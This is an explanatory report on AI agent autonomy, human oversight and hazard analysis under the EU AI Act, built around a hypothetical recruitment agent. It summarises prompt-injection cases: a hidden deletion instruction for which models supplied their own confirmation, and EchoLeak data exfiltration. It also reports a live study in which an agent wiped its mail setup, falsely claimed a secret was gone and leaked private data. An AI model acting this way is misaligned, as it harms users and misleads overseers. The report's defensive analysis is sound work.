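An agent's autonomy level is a poor guide to how well it does its work, since a highly capable agent can stop for approval at every step and a poor one can run all night without supervision.

An agent's permissions are also separate from its autonomy level. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs continuously in the background but can only call a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power. An agent with many tools that regularly asks for feedback has low autonomy and a lot of power. Permissions determine how much damage an agent can do if the approval step fails, so a low autonomy level is a poor reason to grant broad access.

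Autonomy also does not track the severity of harm. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model score 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A model's ratings are rough, and the paper recommends using them only for comparison, but they show that more autonomous actions are not always riskier in real use.

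### One agent, several levels

The recruitment agent has no single autonomy level. In the assessed configuration, it operates at two of Feng and colleagues' levels within one vacancy:

| Action | Recruiter's role | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read applications and search the web | Observer | Bring in false information or a hidden command |
| Rank the applicants | Observer | Push a good applicant out of sight |
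| Propose a shortlist | Approver | Deny someone an interview |
| Book an interview | Approver, through the shortlist | Waste an hour |
| Send a rejection | Approver | Tell someone they have lost the job, with no way to recall the message |

If the provider labelled the whole agent "level 4: approver", an employer could not tell from the label that the agent ranks every applicant before the recruiter sees anything (the second row). A bias against career gaps would take effect in that ranking. With 200 applicants and a shortlist of eight, the recruiter reviews eight proposals and may never open the other 192 files. If the provider used "level 5: observer" instead, an employer might think that no one reads the letters before they go out.

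*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) offers a more precise way to record this. Its model has an ordered set of autonomy levels and an "autonomy profile", κ, which maps each state s and action a to the levels allowed. The example levels are no autonomy, verified (a human must approve first), supervised (a human watches and can intervene) and unsupervised. For the recruitment agent, κ(s, search) would be {unsupervised} in every state, while κ(s, send) would be {verified}. Because the profile depends on the state as well as the action, a provider could also let the agent confirm interview times unsupervised but require approval for any message to an applicant who has complained.

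The automation boundary is then the set of all state–action pairs that require a human decision. An actual provider would write it as a table of rules. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, still has developers assign an application to one of four levels, but also requires them to explain what the level means in practice and why it is appropriate, which is more useful to an assessor than the level itself.

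### Reading the level from code

An assessor can look for the boundary in the agent's software without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, its operating environment, how its agents interact, whether a human is in the loop, and how well people can observe it.

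Some of the evidence is easy to find, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "never", the agent runs without waiting for anyone. An assessor who read only the value would miss that an agent set to "always" may still continue after a delay if nobody answers and an automatic reply is configured.

Three researchers scored the applications. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.65 for the human in the loop but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools or use other frameworks that complicate the review. Code inspection therefore seems better at finding an approval setting than at establishing what the agent can do without approval, which an accurate tool manifest would help establish. Ten applications from one framework are also too few to show how the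 method would perform elsewhere.

Cihon and colleagues recognise that counting approvals is not enough to measure autonomy. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval. Their score also counts the power of an agent's actions as part of its autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues treat that power as a separate property, so the two methods could grade the same agent differently even if assessors agreed on the facts about it.

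### Watching the agent in use

Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how a user and an agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

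This test has a serious flaw as a risk measure. An agent that runs unattended and does its job badly would fail the first round and receive a lower autonomy level, even though nothing in its software stops it from acting alone. A safety assessor needs to know how much the agent can do before anyone has to approve it, but the test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed.

Usage records show how much autonomy users actually give an agent. Anthropic studied interactive sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, when the product asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

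Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Programmers can also test code before they release it, whereas a recruiter has no similar way to test a rejection letter before sending it.

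Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that an automated check reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic thereby moved the automation boundary for users on those plans who had not set a default of their own, though an organisation's administrators can fix one for all its users.

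### When neither the server nor the host asks

A boundary also needs software that stops the agent there. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often software does this for destructive tools under the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's specification says there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call, but it requires no particular mechanism.

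The host, the application the user works in, can show the user an approval prompt before it forwards a tool call. The server that offers the tool can also request approval by sending a question for the host to relay to the user, which is called elicitation in the protocol. But some hosts cannot relay these questions, and the server cannot detect whether the host has already shown a prompt.

The researchers counted a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than the protocol's "destructive" annotation and covers the recruitment agent's e-mail tool.

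They took 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, comprising the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, and two language models classified a sample of 366, with a third resolving disagreements. This left 269 destructive tools. Two people checked 60 of the classified tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. The researchers sorted the tools into five tiers:

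| Tier | What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% (43–88%) |
| T1 | Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% (6.1–44%) |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% (4.4–16%) |
| T3 | Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
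| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The main result is that an estimated 90% of destructive tools fall in T0 or T1, meaning they have no confirmation on the server's side (confidence interval 82% to 95%). The flagging program missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the researchers had listed in full, and they used those 40 to correct the estimate. Leaving out any one of the 40 changes the combined figure by only a few points, but the separate T0 and T1 shares depend heavily on which repositories were in the group.

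T2 offers little protection because the model can supply the confirmation itself. For example, a server might refuse to delete a record until the request contains "confirm=true", and the model can add that. In tests on four agent toolkits, the researchers hid an instruction to delete a note in text that the agent read. When the hidden text did not mention the confirmation, models that attempted the deletion still supplied it and succeeded in 127 of 169 cases. The tests used five low-cost models, one of which never attempted the deletion, so the rate may not hold for stronger models.

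The hosts rarely made up for the servers' shortcomings. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 finished applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. Seven asked the user for approval before ordinary tool calls. One relied on the annotations, and another used a language model to judge the call. The other 32, including all 16 toolkits, had no approval step by default, although many of the toolkits offered one that developers could switch on.

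When the researchers paired the sampled tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowered this to 47.5%, so the figure depends considerably on the choice of applications. It also reflects default settings and weights each application equally, so it is a poor estimate of how many real deletions go unapproved.

If every host prompted users for each tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share for tools the program flagged would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to answer prompts for 82.6% of the pairs in which a flagged tool turned out to be harmless, up from 32.5%.

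Even then, the recruitment agent's e-mail tool would run without approval because it is labeled non-destructive. Codex CLI, the host that decides from annotations, would require approval, since it exempts a non-destructive tool only if the tool does not reach outside systems. Whether a recruiter sees a rejection letter before it goes out could therefore depend on a detail of a host application that the provider didn't write. A provider avoids this by enforcing approval in its own mail gateway, which works the same way under any host.

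### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 3, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

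"Commensurate" means that the level of oversight should vary with the action. A recruiter need not approve each web search, but an irrevocable letter that loses someone a job needs more oversight. Where someone can still undo the result, monitoring with a reliable way to intervene may be enough. The article lists autonomy alongside risk and context, so an agent that does more on its own needs stronger oversight even if each of its actions stays the same.

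Agreed methods for judging this are still in preparation. Public comments on a draft European standard on human oversight close on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft's listing by the German standards body DIN. Nannini and colleagues write that the separate draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they identify its risk-related characteristics.

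### Do approvers become rubber stamps?

Critics doubt that keeping a human in the loop does much good. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that the law relies on oversight without evidence that it works. A common explanation for why oversight fails is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

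Considerable evidence supports the critics. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this rate alone proves little because most of the prompts are probably harmless. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

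Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and may have been less careful than an engineer at work. Even so, the setting alone does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within the same experiment.

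A recruiter faces similar pressure. Approving 192 rejection letters at ten seconds each takes 32 minutes, and ten seconds is not enough to open a CV. The recruiter would catch a letter with the wrong name but probably not an unfair ranking.

Approvers may also be blamed. If a rejected applicant complains, the log will show that a recruiter clicked "approve", even if the recruiter had no realistic chance to see the problem. The Act partly addresses this by placing its duties on the provider and the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not prevent an employer from disciplining the recruiter. Such discipline would be harder to justify if the log also recorded what the recruiter could see and how long the message was open.

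In defense of oversight, Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from this view, but its data lend it some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may take more care over a few meaningful decisions than over many small ones, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

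Others want better evidence of what overseers do. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, argues that deployers should record a decision and a reason for every consequential action, and promotes an open-source tool for doing so. In the comments, Remy Wehrung replies that this starts too late. If an agent can read, export and delete data, Wehrung would first ask why anyone granted those three permissions together. The two proposals complement each other fairly well. Removing unnecessary permissions leaves fewer actions to approve, and recording the decisions and reasons for the remaining actions lets an outsider check whether the approvals were meaningful.

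The best reply to the rubber-stamp objection would be to test the oversight itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist would confirm that the recruitment agent has an "approve" button. After Anthropic's experiment, the button should count as only weak evidence that the oversight is "effective", the law's word.

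### Which level to assess

If a deployer can change the automation boundary, an assessor should examine the most autonomous setting the provider offers, separately for each consequential action. The Act does not state this rule, but providers must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the Claude Code data make it quite foreseeable that people will relax approvals as they gain experience. Using a setting the provider offers may not be misuse at all.

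This is demanding for flexible products, because the provider has to justify settings that few customers may choose. The provider can reduce the work by fixing the boundary. If the mail gateway blocks every unapproved letter and the employer cannot change that, the assessor can assume that every letter sent was approved and concentrate on whether recruiters approve letters properly.

The default setting should be examined separately because many customers never change it. Cihon and colleagues found that developers using AutoGen mostly kept its standard arrangements for human oversight. The main question at the default is how well approval works at realistic volumes, for example on the 150th letter of the afternoon, while at the most autonomous setting it is what happens when nobody reviews the agent's output.

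Suppose the software company adds a switch that lets the agent send routine rejections automatically, and ships the agent with the switch off. The company should still assess the agent with the switch on. It could instead tell employers in the instructions not to turn it on, but removing the switch would be much better evidence that no letter goes out unread.

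## How are an agent's hazards identified?

A provider identifies an agent's hazards by working out how its tools, its autonomy and the people around it could combine to harm someone. Article 9(2) of the AI Act divides risk management into four steps. First, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system's intended use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. Second, it estimates and evaluates the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Third, it evaluates any other risks revealed by monitoring data once the system is on the market. Fourth, it adopts measures to address the risks.

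The first step, identifying hazards, is particularly hard for an agent because four tools that are easy to describe individually can run in thousands of different orders.

### The steps in the draft standard

The Act does not explain how to carry out the four steps, but the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, sets out a more detailed process. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version of the draft that went out for comment in May, carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. Its scope and definitions are free to read, but the requirements are public only as clause titles, which show the order of the analysis. The right-hand column applies the titles to the recruitment agent.

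| Clause | Step | Question for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.1 | Intended purpose | Who uses it, for which vacancies and with which approvals? |
| 6.2.2 | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | What might hurried recruiters, dishonest applicants or other agents do? |
| 6.2.3 | Characteristics related to risks | Which tools, data, memory and autonomy does it have? |
| 6.2.4 | Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations | How could these expose someone to harm? |
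| 6.3 | Risk estimation | How likely and how severe is the harm? |
| 7 | Risk evaluation | Does the risk meet the provider's own criteria? |
| 9 | Risk control | What can the provider remove, restrict or explain, and what risk is left? |
| 10 | Overall residual risk | Are the remaining risks acceptable when taken together? |

The criteria for acceptable risk come earlier, in clause 4, under management responsibilities and policy. This order is sensible because a provider that chose its criteria after seeing the results could choose ones its product already meets.

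The catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the high-risk rules start to apply. That date may slip. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported more than 400 requests for reconsideration of this draft alone.

### Purpose, misuse and characteristics

An agent's stated purpose determines what the hazard analysis must cover. From "ranks applicants for office jobs and proposes a shortlist to a recruiter", an analyst can identify whom the agent could hurt and how. If the purpose were "helps with personnel work", the analysis would also have to cover dismissals and pay, which involve different victims and harms.

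Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that this approach fails for general agents. Risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity someone can estimate. A general agent does whatever its user needs, can chain actions in ways that no developer anticipated, and changes its surroundings as it works, which alters the probability of harm. On this view, better data or more testing would not solve the problem. But Faroldi accepts that risk assessment can work for an agent in a sufficiently closed setting, such as a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. The recruitment agent is fairly close to that case because it has one purpose and four tools, although the CVs and web pages it reads can contain anything.

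The draft standard's notes on misuse include intentional and unintentional misuse by all relevant types of user, and the standard defines a user as anyone who interacts with the system in operation. An applicant who writes to the agent's mailbox could therefore count as a user. The provider would have to consider applicants who try to manipulate their ranking as well as recruiters who approve shortlists without reading them.

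Article 9(2) is slightly awkward on misuse, because it ties the duty to adopt measures to the risks found under the intended purpose and does not mention misuse again. The draft is clearer, since its criteria for acceptable risk have to cover both intended use and misuse.

The next step is to list the characteristics that affect risk. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security and describes agents along seven dimensions that are useful for this, each running from least to most flexible. The recruitment agent is at the flexible end on three of them: it takes in arbitrary outside data, the model chooses the order of steps, and its tools can change things as well as read them. It is in the middle for choice of tools, because the provider has fixed the list. The remaining dimensions are memory, access to sensitive data and the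 user interface.

The dimensions affect different parts of the risk. In the survey's analysis, outside data, memory and tools give an attacker more ways in. A flexible workflow makes the model more likely to go wrong. Access to sensitive data, powerful actions and a rich interface make the consequences worse. A provider can use this to see what a design change would achieve. For example, removing the web search would close one way in, but a mistaken rejection letter would do just as much damage.

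### Hazards that tools and autonomy add

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. The recruitment agent is permitted to write to applicants, so a rejection letter to the best candidate would pass every permission check.

Errors can also spread from tool to tool. For example, the web search might return a page about a different company with the same name as an applicant's former employer. The agent would then record the employment as unconfirmed, lower the applicant's score and draft a rejection, even though every step after the search worked as designed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a classification of agent failures, describes a similar path, in which a fact invented by the model leads to a wrong tool call, which then affects later steps. Long runs make this more likely. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a run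 with no errors is about 82%.

Commands hidden in a CV or web page are an example of indirect prompt injection, an attack through content that the agent retrieves. The attacker needs no access to the agent. Kim and colleagues describe an incident known as EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company e-mail caused an AI assistant to send sensitive data to an attacker without any action by the user. The recruitment agent is an obvious target because every applicant could gain from manipulating it.

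Irreversible actions, such as sending a rejection letter, become more dangerous as an agent gains autonomy, because an unattended agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone checks its work.

With persistent memory, one bad input can affect later tasks. If the agent keeps notes from one vacancy to the next, a false note about a university could lower the scores of that university's graduates for months. The cause would be hard to trace, because the document that produced the note would not appear in the records of the later vacancies.

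When agents interact, one agent's output becomes another's input. Applicants may use their own agents to write applications and answer questions. The recruitment agent cannot reliably tell whether an applicant has read the messages sent in their name.

### What the security lists cover

Providers can start from a published list of these hazards. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released one for agents in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario name the ten categories and give an example incident for six of them.

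| Category | What goes wrong | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its scope | None named |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a component the agent relies on | GitHub MCP exploit |
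| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted memory changes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None named |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads and grows | None named |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation wins approval for a harmful action | None named |
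| Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues its own course | Replit |

According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors helped with the list. It therefore reflects expert agreement, and its order is a poor guide to how often each problem occurs. The evidence behind it has since grown. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security) reports that the 2025 edition of a related OWASP report covered plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists known vulnerabilities and breaches. In one supply chain attack in March 2026, a compromised version of a component that dozens of agent frameworks use was online for three hours, and developers downloaded it nearly 47,000 times.

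Kim and colleagues describe six routes of attack and seven risks, focusing on how one problem leads to another. Untrusted input can make the model follow the wrong instructions, let data flow where it should not, or lead to mistakes. These can in turn cause leaks, unauthorised actions or a drain on resources. All six routes can make an agent follow the wrong instructions, so a provider that blocks only hidden text in CVs has dealt with just one of them.

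*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a later survey, records 660 links between 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, or a little over two per attack. A provider could use such a catalogue to check its own list for gaps, although a link does not show how well the safeguard works in a particular product.

These sources are about security, so they are incomplete as a basis for Article 9. For example, a ranking that penalises career gaps is a hazard even without an attacker, and it fits none of OWASP's ten categories. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, makes a related criticism of testing, that attack exercises on generative AI concentrate on the model instead of the whole system and lack a connection to real-world harm.

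### What happened when researchers tried to break live agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (a different work from the survey of the same name), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in a live laboratory setting. The agents had e-mail accounts, chat access, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access to a virtual computer. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to find weaknesses, and the study describes eleven cases.

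In one case, someone other than an agent's owner shared a secret with the agent, which agreed to delete the e-mail containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting e-mail, so with that person's approval it reset its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. A review of the agent's tool list might have missed this hazard, because it came partly from a missing tool.

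The same agent later gave a non-owner a list of 124 e-mail records and the full text of nine unrelated messages. Another agent refused a direct request for its owner's Social Security number (planted, fictional data) but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, in the unredacted text of an e-mail. The recruitment agent could fail in the same way if its provider checked only for requests that mention sensitive data and ignored the contents of the documents the agent handles. In other cases, unsafe practices spread between agents, and agents passed on defamatory claims.

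These agents were not highly autonomous in practice. They rarely used the features that let them act without a prompt, and they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. Broad access caused damage even though people started most of the actions, which supports treating permissions separately from autonomy.

The study shows that such failures can happen, but it does not estimate how often. The researchers were looking for failures, the software was at an early stage, and the agents had far more access than a recruitment agent needs. Some attacks also failed, as when an agent refused to help forge the sender of an e-mail. A provider should therefore use the cases to add hazards to its list, and use other sources to estimate their probabilities.

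### Can a provider check every sequence?

If an agent can call any of k tools at each of n steps, it can produce kⁿ different sequences. With four tools and six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. A fifth tool raises the total to 5⁶ = 15,625, nearly four times as many. Real runs are longer. An agent that reads 200 applications one at a time takes at least 200 steps, and with four tools the number of possible sequences is at least 4²⁰⁰, which has 121 digits. On this argument, no provider can examine everything its agent might do.

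The arithmetic is correct, but the number of sequences is a poor measure of the number of hazards. In 1,909 of the 4,096 six-step sequences, the agent reads applications and later sends an e-mail. All of these have the same possible hazard, that one applicant's data could reach someone else, and one check on outgoing mail can address it in every case.

The provider can therefore group sequences by effect. Before the recruitment agent books an interview or sends an e-mail, three facts matter: whether it has read applications, whether it has read web pages and whether a recruiter has approved the action. These yes-or-no facts give eight combinations for each of the two actions, so the provider has 16 cases to examine, however many steps the run takes. A fifth tool that posts to a chat service would add eight cases, while one that searches another website would add none, because it has the same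 effect as the existing search.

Grouping works only if the provider has identified the effects correctly. The web search sends each query to an outside company, although it appears only to read. If the agent searches for an applicant's name together with an illness mentioned in the application, it discloses medical information. Once the provider treats a search as an outgoing action too, it has 24 cases. Undeclared side effects, like those Shi and colleagues found in tool code, cause the same problem.

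Grouping also hides some hazards. One mistaken rejection and 200 mistaken rejections have the same type of effect, so the provider has to consider quantity separately. The values that the agent passes to a tool also matter, because "read, then send" is the same sequence whether the letter goes to the right person or the wrong one. Discrimination is even harder to find this way, because the agent may follow an identical sequence for every applicant, and the harm appears only when the scores are compared.

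### Published hazard analyses of agents

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the losses people want to prevent and look for actions that could lead to them. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. STPA suits agents because the tools in a harmful sequence may all be working properly.

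For each action, the analyst considers whether harm could follow if the system takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the e-mail tool, this would cover a rejection sent to a good candidate, an invitation never sent, a letter sent before approval, and a batch that stops halfway so that some applicants hear nothing. The work grows in proportion to the number of actions but is still considerable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios leading to a loss.

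*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change events and send e-mail. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its message to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked it and every tool has worked.

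The researchers listed the people affected and what each of them valued, then turned those values into losses. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Other participants value timely notice, so a late message is one too. From these losses they derived two requirements, which they rewrote as rules that software can check:

- An e-mail must not contain event details that are private to the recipient, unless the user explicitly allows it.
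- After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one e-mail to every participant.

They then built a formal model of the agent and had a program search every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside e-mail. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

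This is stronger evidence than a set of successful trials, because the search covered every run within its limit. But it applies to a model of the agent, and the researchers still planned to enforce the rules in a working product. The result also depends on private data being labeled correctly and on the researchers identifying the right losses. If they had left out privacy, the program would not have checked for leaks.

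In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a larger system, a generic coding agent inside an AI company. They rejected several traditional methods because these can miss hazards that come from interactions between components. One rejected method was failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail. They defined six losses and eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the agent's actual capabilities or autonomy level.

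They also examined who controls the safeguards, using companies' published safety frameworks and existing law. In these sources, they found someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. They note that such a role may exist without being public. The provider of the recruitment agent could look for the same gap by checking whether its own file states who may tighten an approval rule as well as who may relax it.

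Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly produce different hazard lists from the same sources. An authority therefore has no single correct list to compare with a provider's, but it can check whether the provider recorded its reasoning and whether an obvious hazard is missing.

### Estimating harm, especially to rights

After identifying a hazardous situation, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm. *AI Risk Management* defines severity as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard, which "does not imply numerical measure". That caution is justified for agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates the severity of failures by how far the harm spreads, whether it is reversible, how autonomous the agent was and how easily someone could detect the problem in time, but it describes these ratings as illustrative judgements, not validated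 scores.

Numbers can make such judgements look more exact than they are. If a provider scores probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, a frequent but trivial booking error (5 × 1) gets the same score as a rare leak of medical records (1 × 5), although few people would consider them equally serious.

For a bounded agent, Faroldi suggests adding up the probabilities that it will break each of a set of constraints during a run. A provider could measure that probability for a constraint such as "Never send one applicant's data to another", but for "Treat applicants fairly" someone would first have to decide what counts as a violation.

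Harm to fundamental rights is particularly hard to score, and a scale from "minor injury" to "death" is of little help. The draft defines harm to include any "interference" with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. If the agent looked up an applicant's private life online without permission and then ignored what it found, that could still count as harm to privacy. Many rights allow interference under certain conditions, so the provider also has to consider whether the law permits it.

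The probability of harm is hard to estimate because victims rarely know enough to complain. A rejected applicant cannot see how the agent scored the others, and the employer may not notice a pattern either. Suppose 20 of 200 equally qualified applicants have career gaps, and none of them appears on a shortlist of eight. Random selection would produce this result about 42% of the time, so one vacancy is weak evidence of bias. The same result in five such vacancies in a row would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The provider may be able to see the pattern across many employers, which gives it a stronger reason to look for bias than any single customer has.

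Risk evaluation compares the estimate with the provider's criteria. For discrimination, a criterion might set the largest acceptable difference in scores between applications that differ only in a career gap. The draft describes consultation as useful for setting criteria and allows it to include representatives of affected groups, such as advocacy organisations. Consulting them would help here because a software company may not know which differences matter most to parents returning to work.

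### A hazard table for the recruitment agent

The table below shows how a provider might record part of the analysis. The entries are hypothetical, and a real file would contain more rows and the evidence for each control. Memory is not a tool, but it appears in the table because the provider has to decide whether to include it.

| Tool or function | Autonomy | Hazardous situation | Harm | Control | Residual risk |
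|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read applications | Runs alone | A CV contains instructions aimed at the model | Honest applicants lose interviews | The reading step can return only scores in a fixed format | A CV may still distort its own score |
| Rank applicants | Runs alone | People with career gaps apply, and the recruiter sees only the top eight | Discrimination | Leave employment dates out of the ranking; recruiter checks some low-ranked files | Other details may reveal the gap |
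| Search the web: results | Runs alone | The search finds someone with the same name | An applicant loses an interview over another person's record | Search only for employers and qualifications | A page about an employer may be wrong |
| Search the web: queries | Runs alone | A query includes health details from an application | Interference with privacy | Software removes everything except employer and qualification names | An employer's name may itself be revealing |
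| Book interviews | After shortlist approval | The only slot offered is one that a disabled applicant cannot attend | Unequal access to the job | Applicant chooses from several slots or asks for another | The applicant may not want to disclose a need |
| Send e-mail | After message approval | The agent confuses two applicants' files | A stranger learns private information, and no one can recall the message | Mail gateway checks the recipient; fixed text for rejections | A correctly addressed letter may contain the wrong decision |
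| Keep memory | Would run alone | A false note from one vacancy affects the next | Repeated unfair rejections | No memory between vacancies | None from this source while memory stays off |

The ranking row perhaps has the weakest control, even though ranking sends nothing outside the agent. Removing dates may not remove the bias, and a recruiter who checks only a few low-ranked files will miss most of the people affected. The accident in the e-mail row is more visible, but software can prevent much of it.

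### Choosing controls and judging the whole

Article 9(5) sets an order for controls. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as that is technically feasible. It then adds protective measures for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The draft standard also has a clause on a hierarchy of risk control.

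For the recruitment agent, turning off memory is a design measure, the recipient check is a protective measure, and a warning in the manual not to rely on the ranking is information. The order matters because a provider can write a warning in an afternoon, while redesigning the ranking may take months. Filters that look for malicious text are protective measures too, but Kim and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to them often get past model-based filters. Limiting what the reading step can return is more dependable because it still restricts the damage when a filter misses malicious text.

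Controls can create new hazards. Leaving out employment dates might hide relevant experience, and a strict query filter might stop the agent from checking a foreign qualification, which would disadvantage applicants from abroad. The provider therefore has to examine the agent again with its controls in place.

It also has to judge the remaining risks together. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each of the seven rows leaves an applicant with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of harm. Each risk might look acceptable alone, but together they give each applicant about a 0.7% chance of at least one harm. In a vacancy with 200 applicants, an average of 1.4 people would be harmed.

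The controls may also depend on the same person. Requiring an approval for each of the seven rows could cause approval fatigue and leave applicants less safe than requiring only two that a recruiter has time to read.

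## What can testing before release show about an agent?

Testing can show how often an agent failed under stated conditions and put an upper limit on how often it would fail if those conditions continued, but it cannot rule out rare failures. For the recruitment agent, tests can replace some guesses in the hazard analysis with measured rates, such as how often the agent picks the wrong recipient for a letter. How useful these rates are depends on how many runs produced them and how closely the test resembles an employer's real vacancies.

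### What the law requires

The current text of Article 9(6), on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test a high-risk system to find the most suitable risk controls, and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. In practice, this means testing before choosing the controls and again once they are in place.

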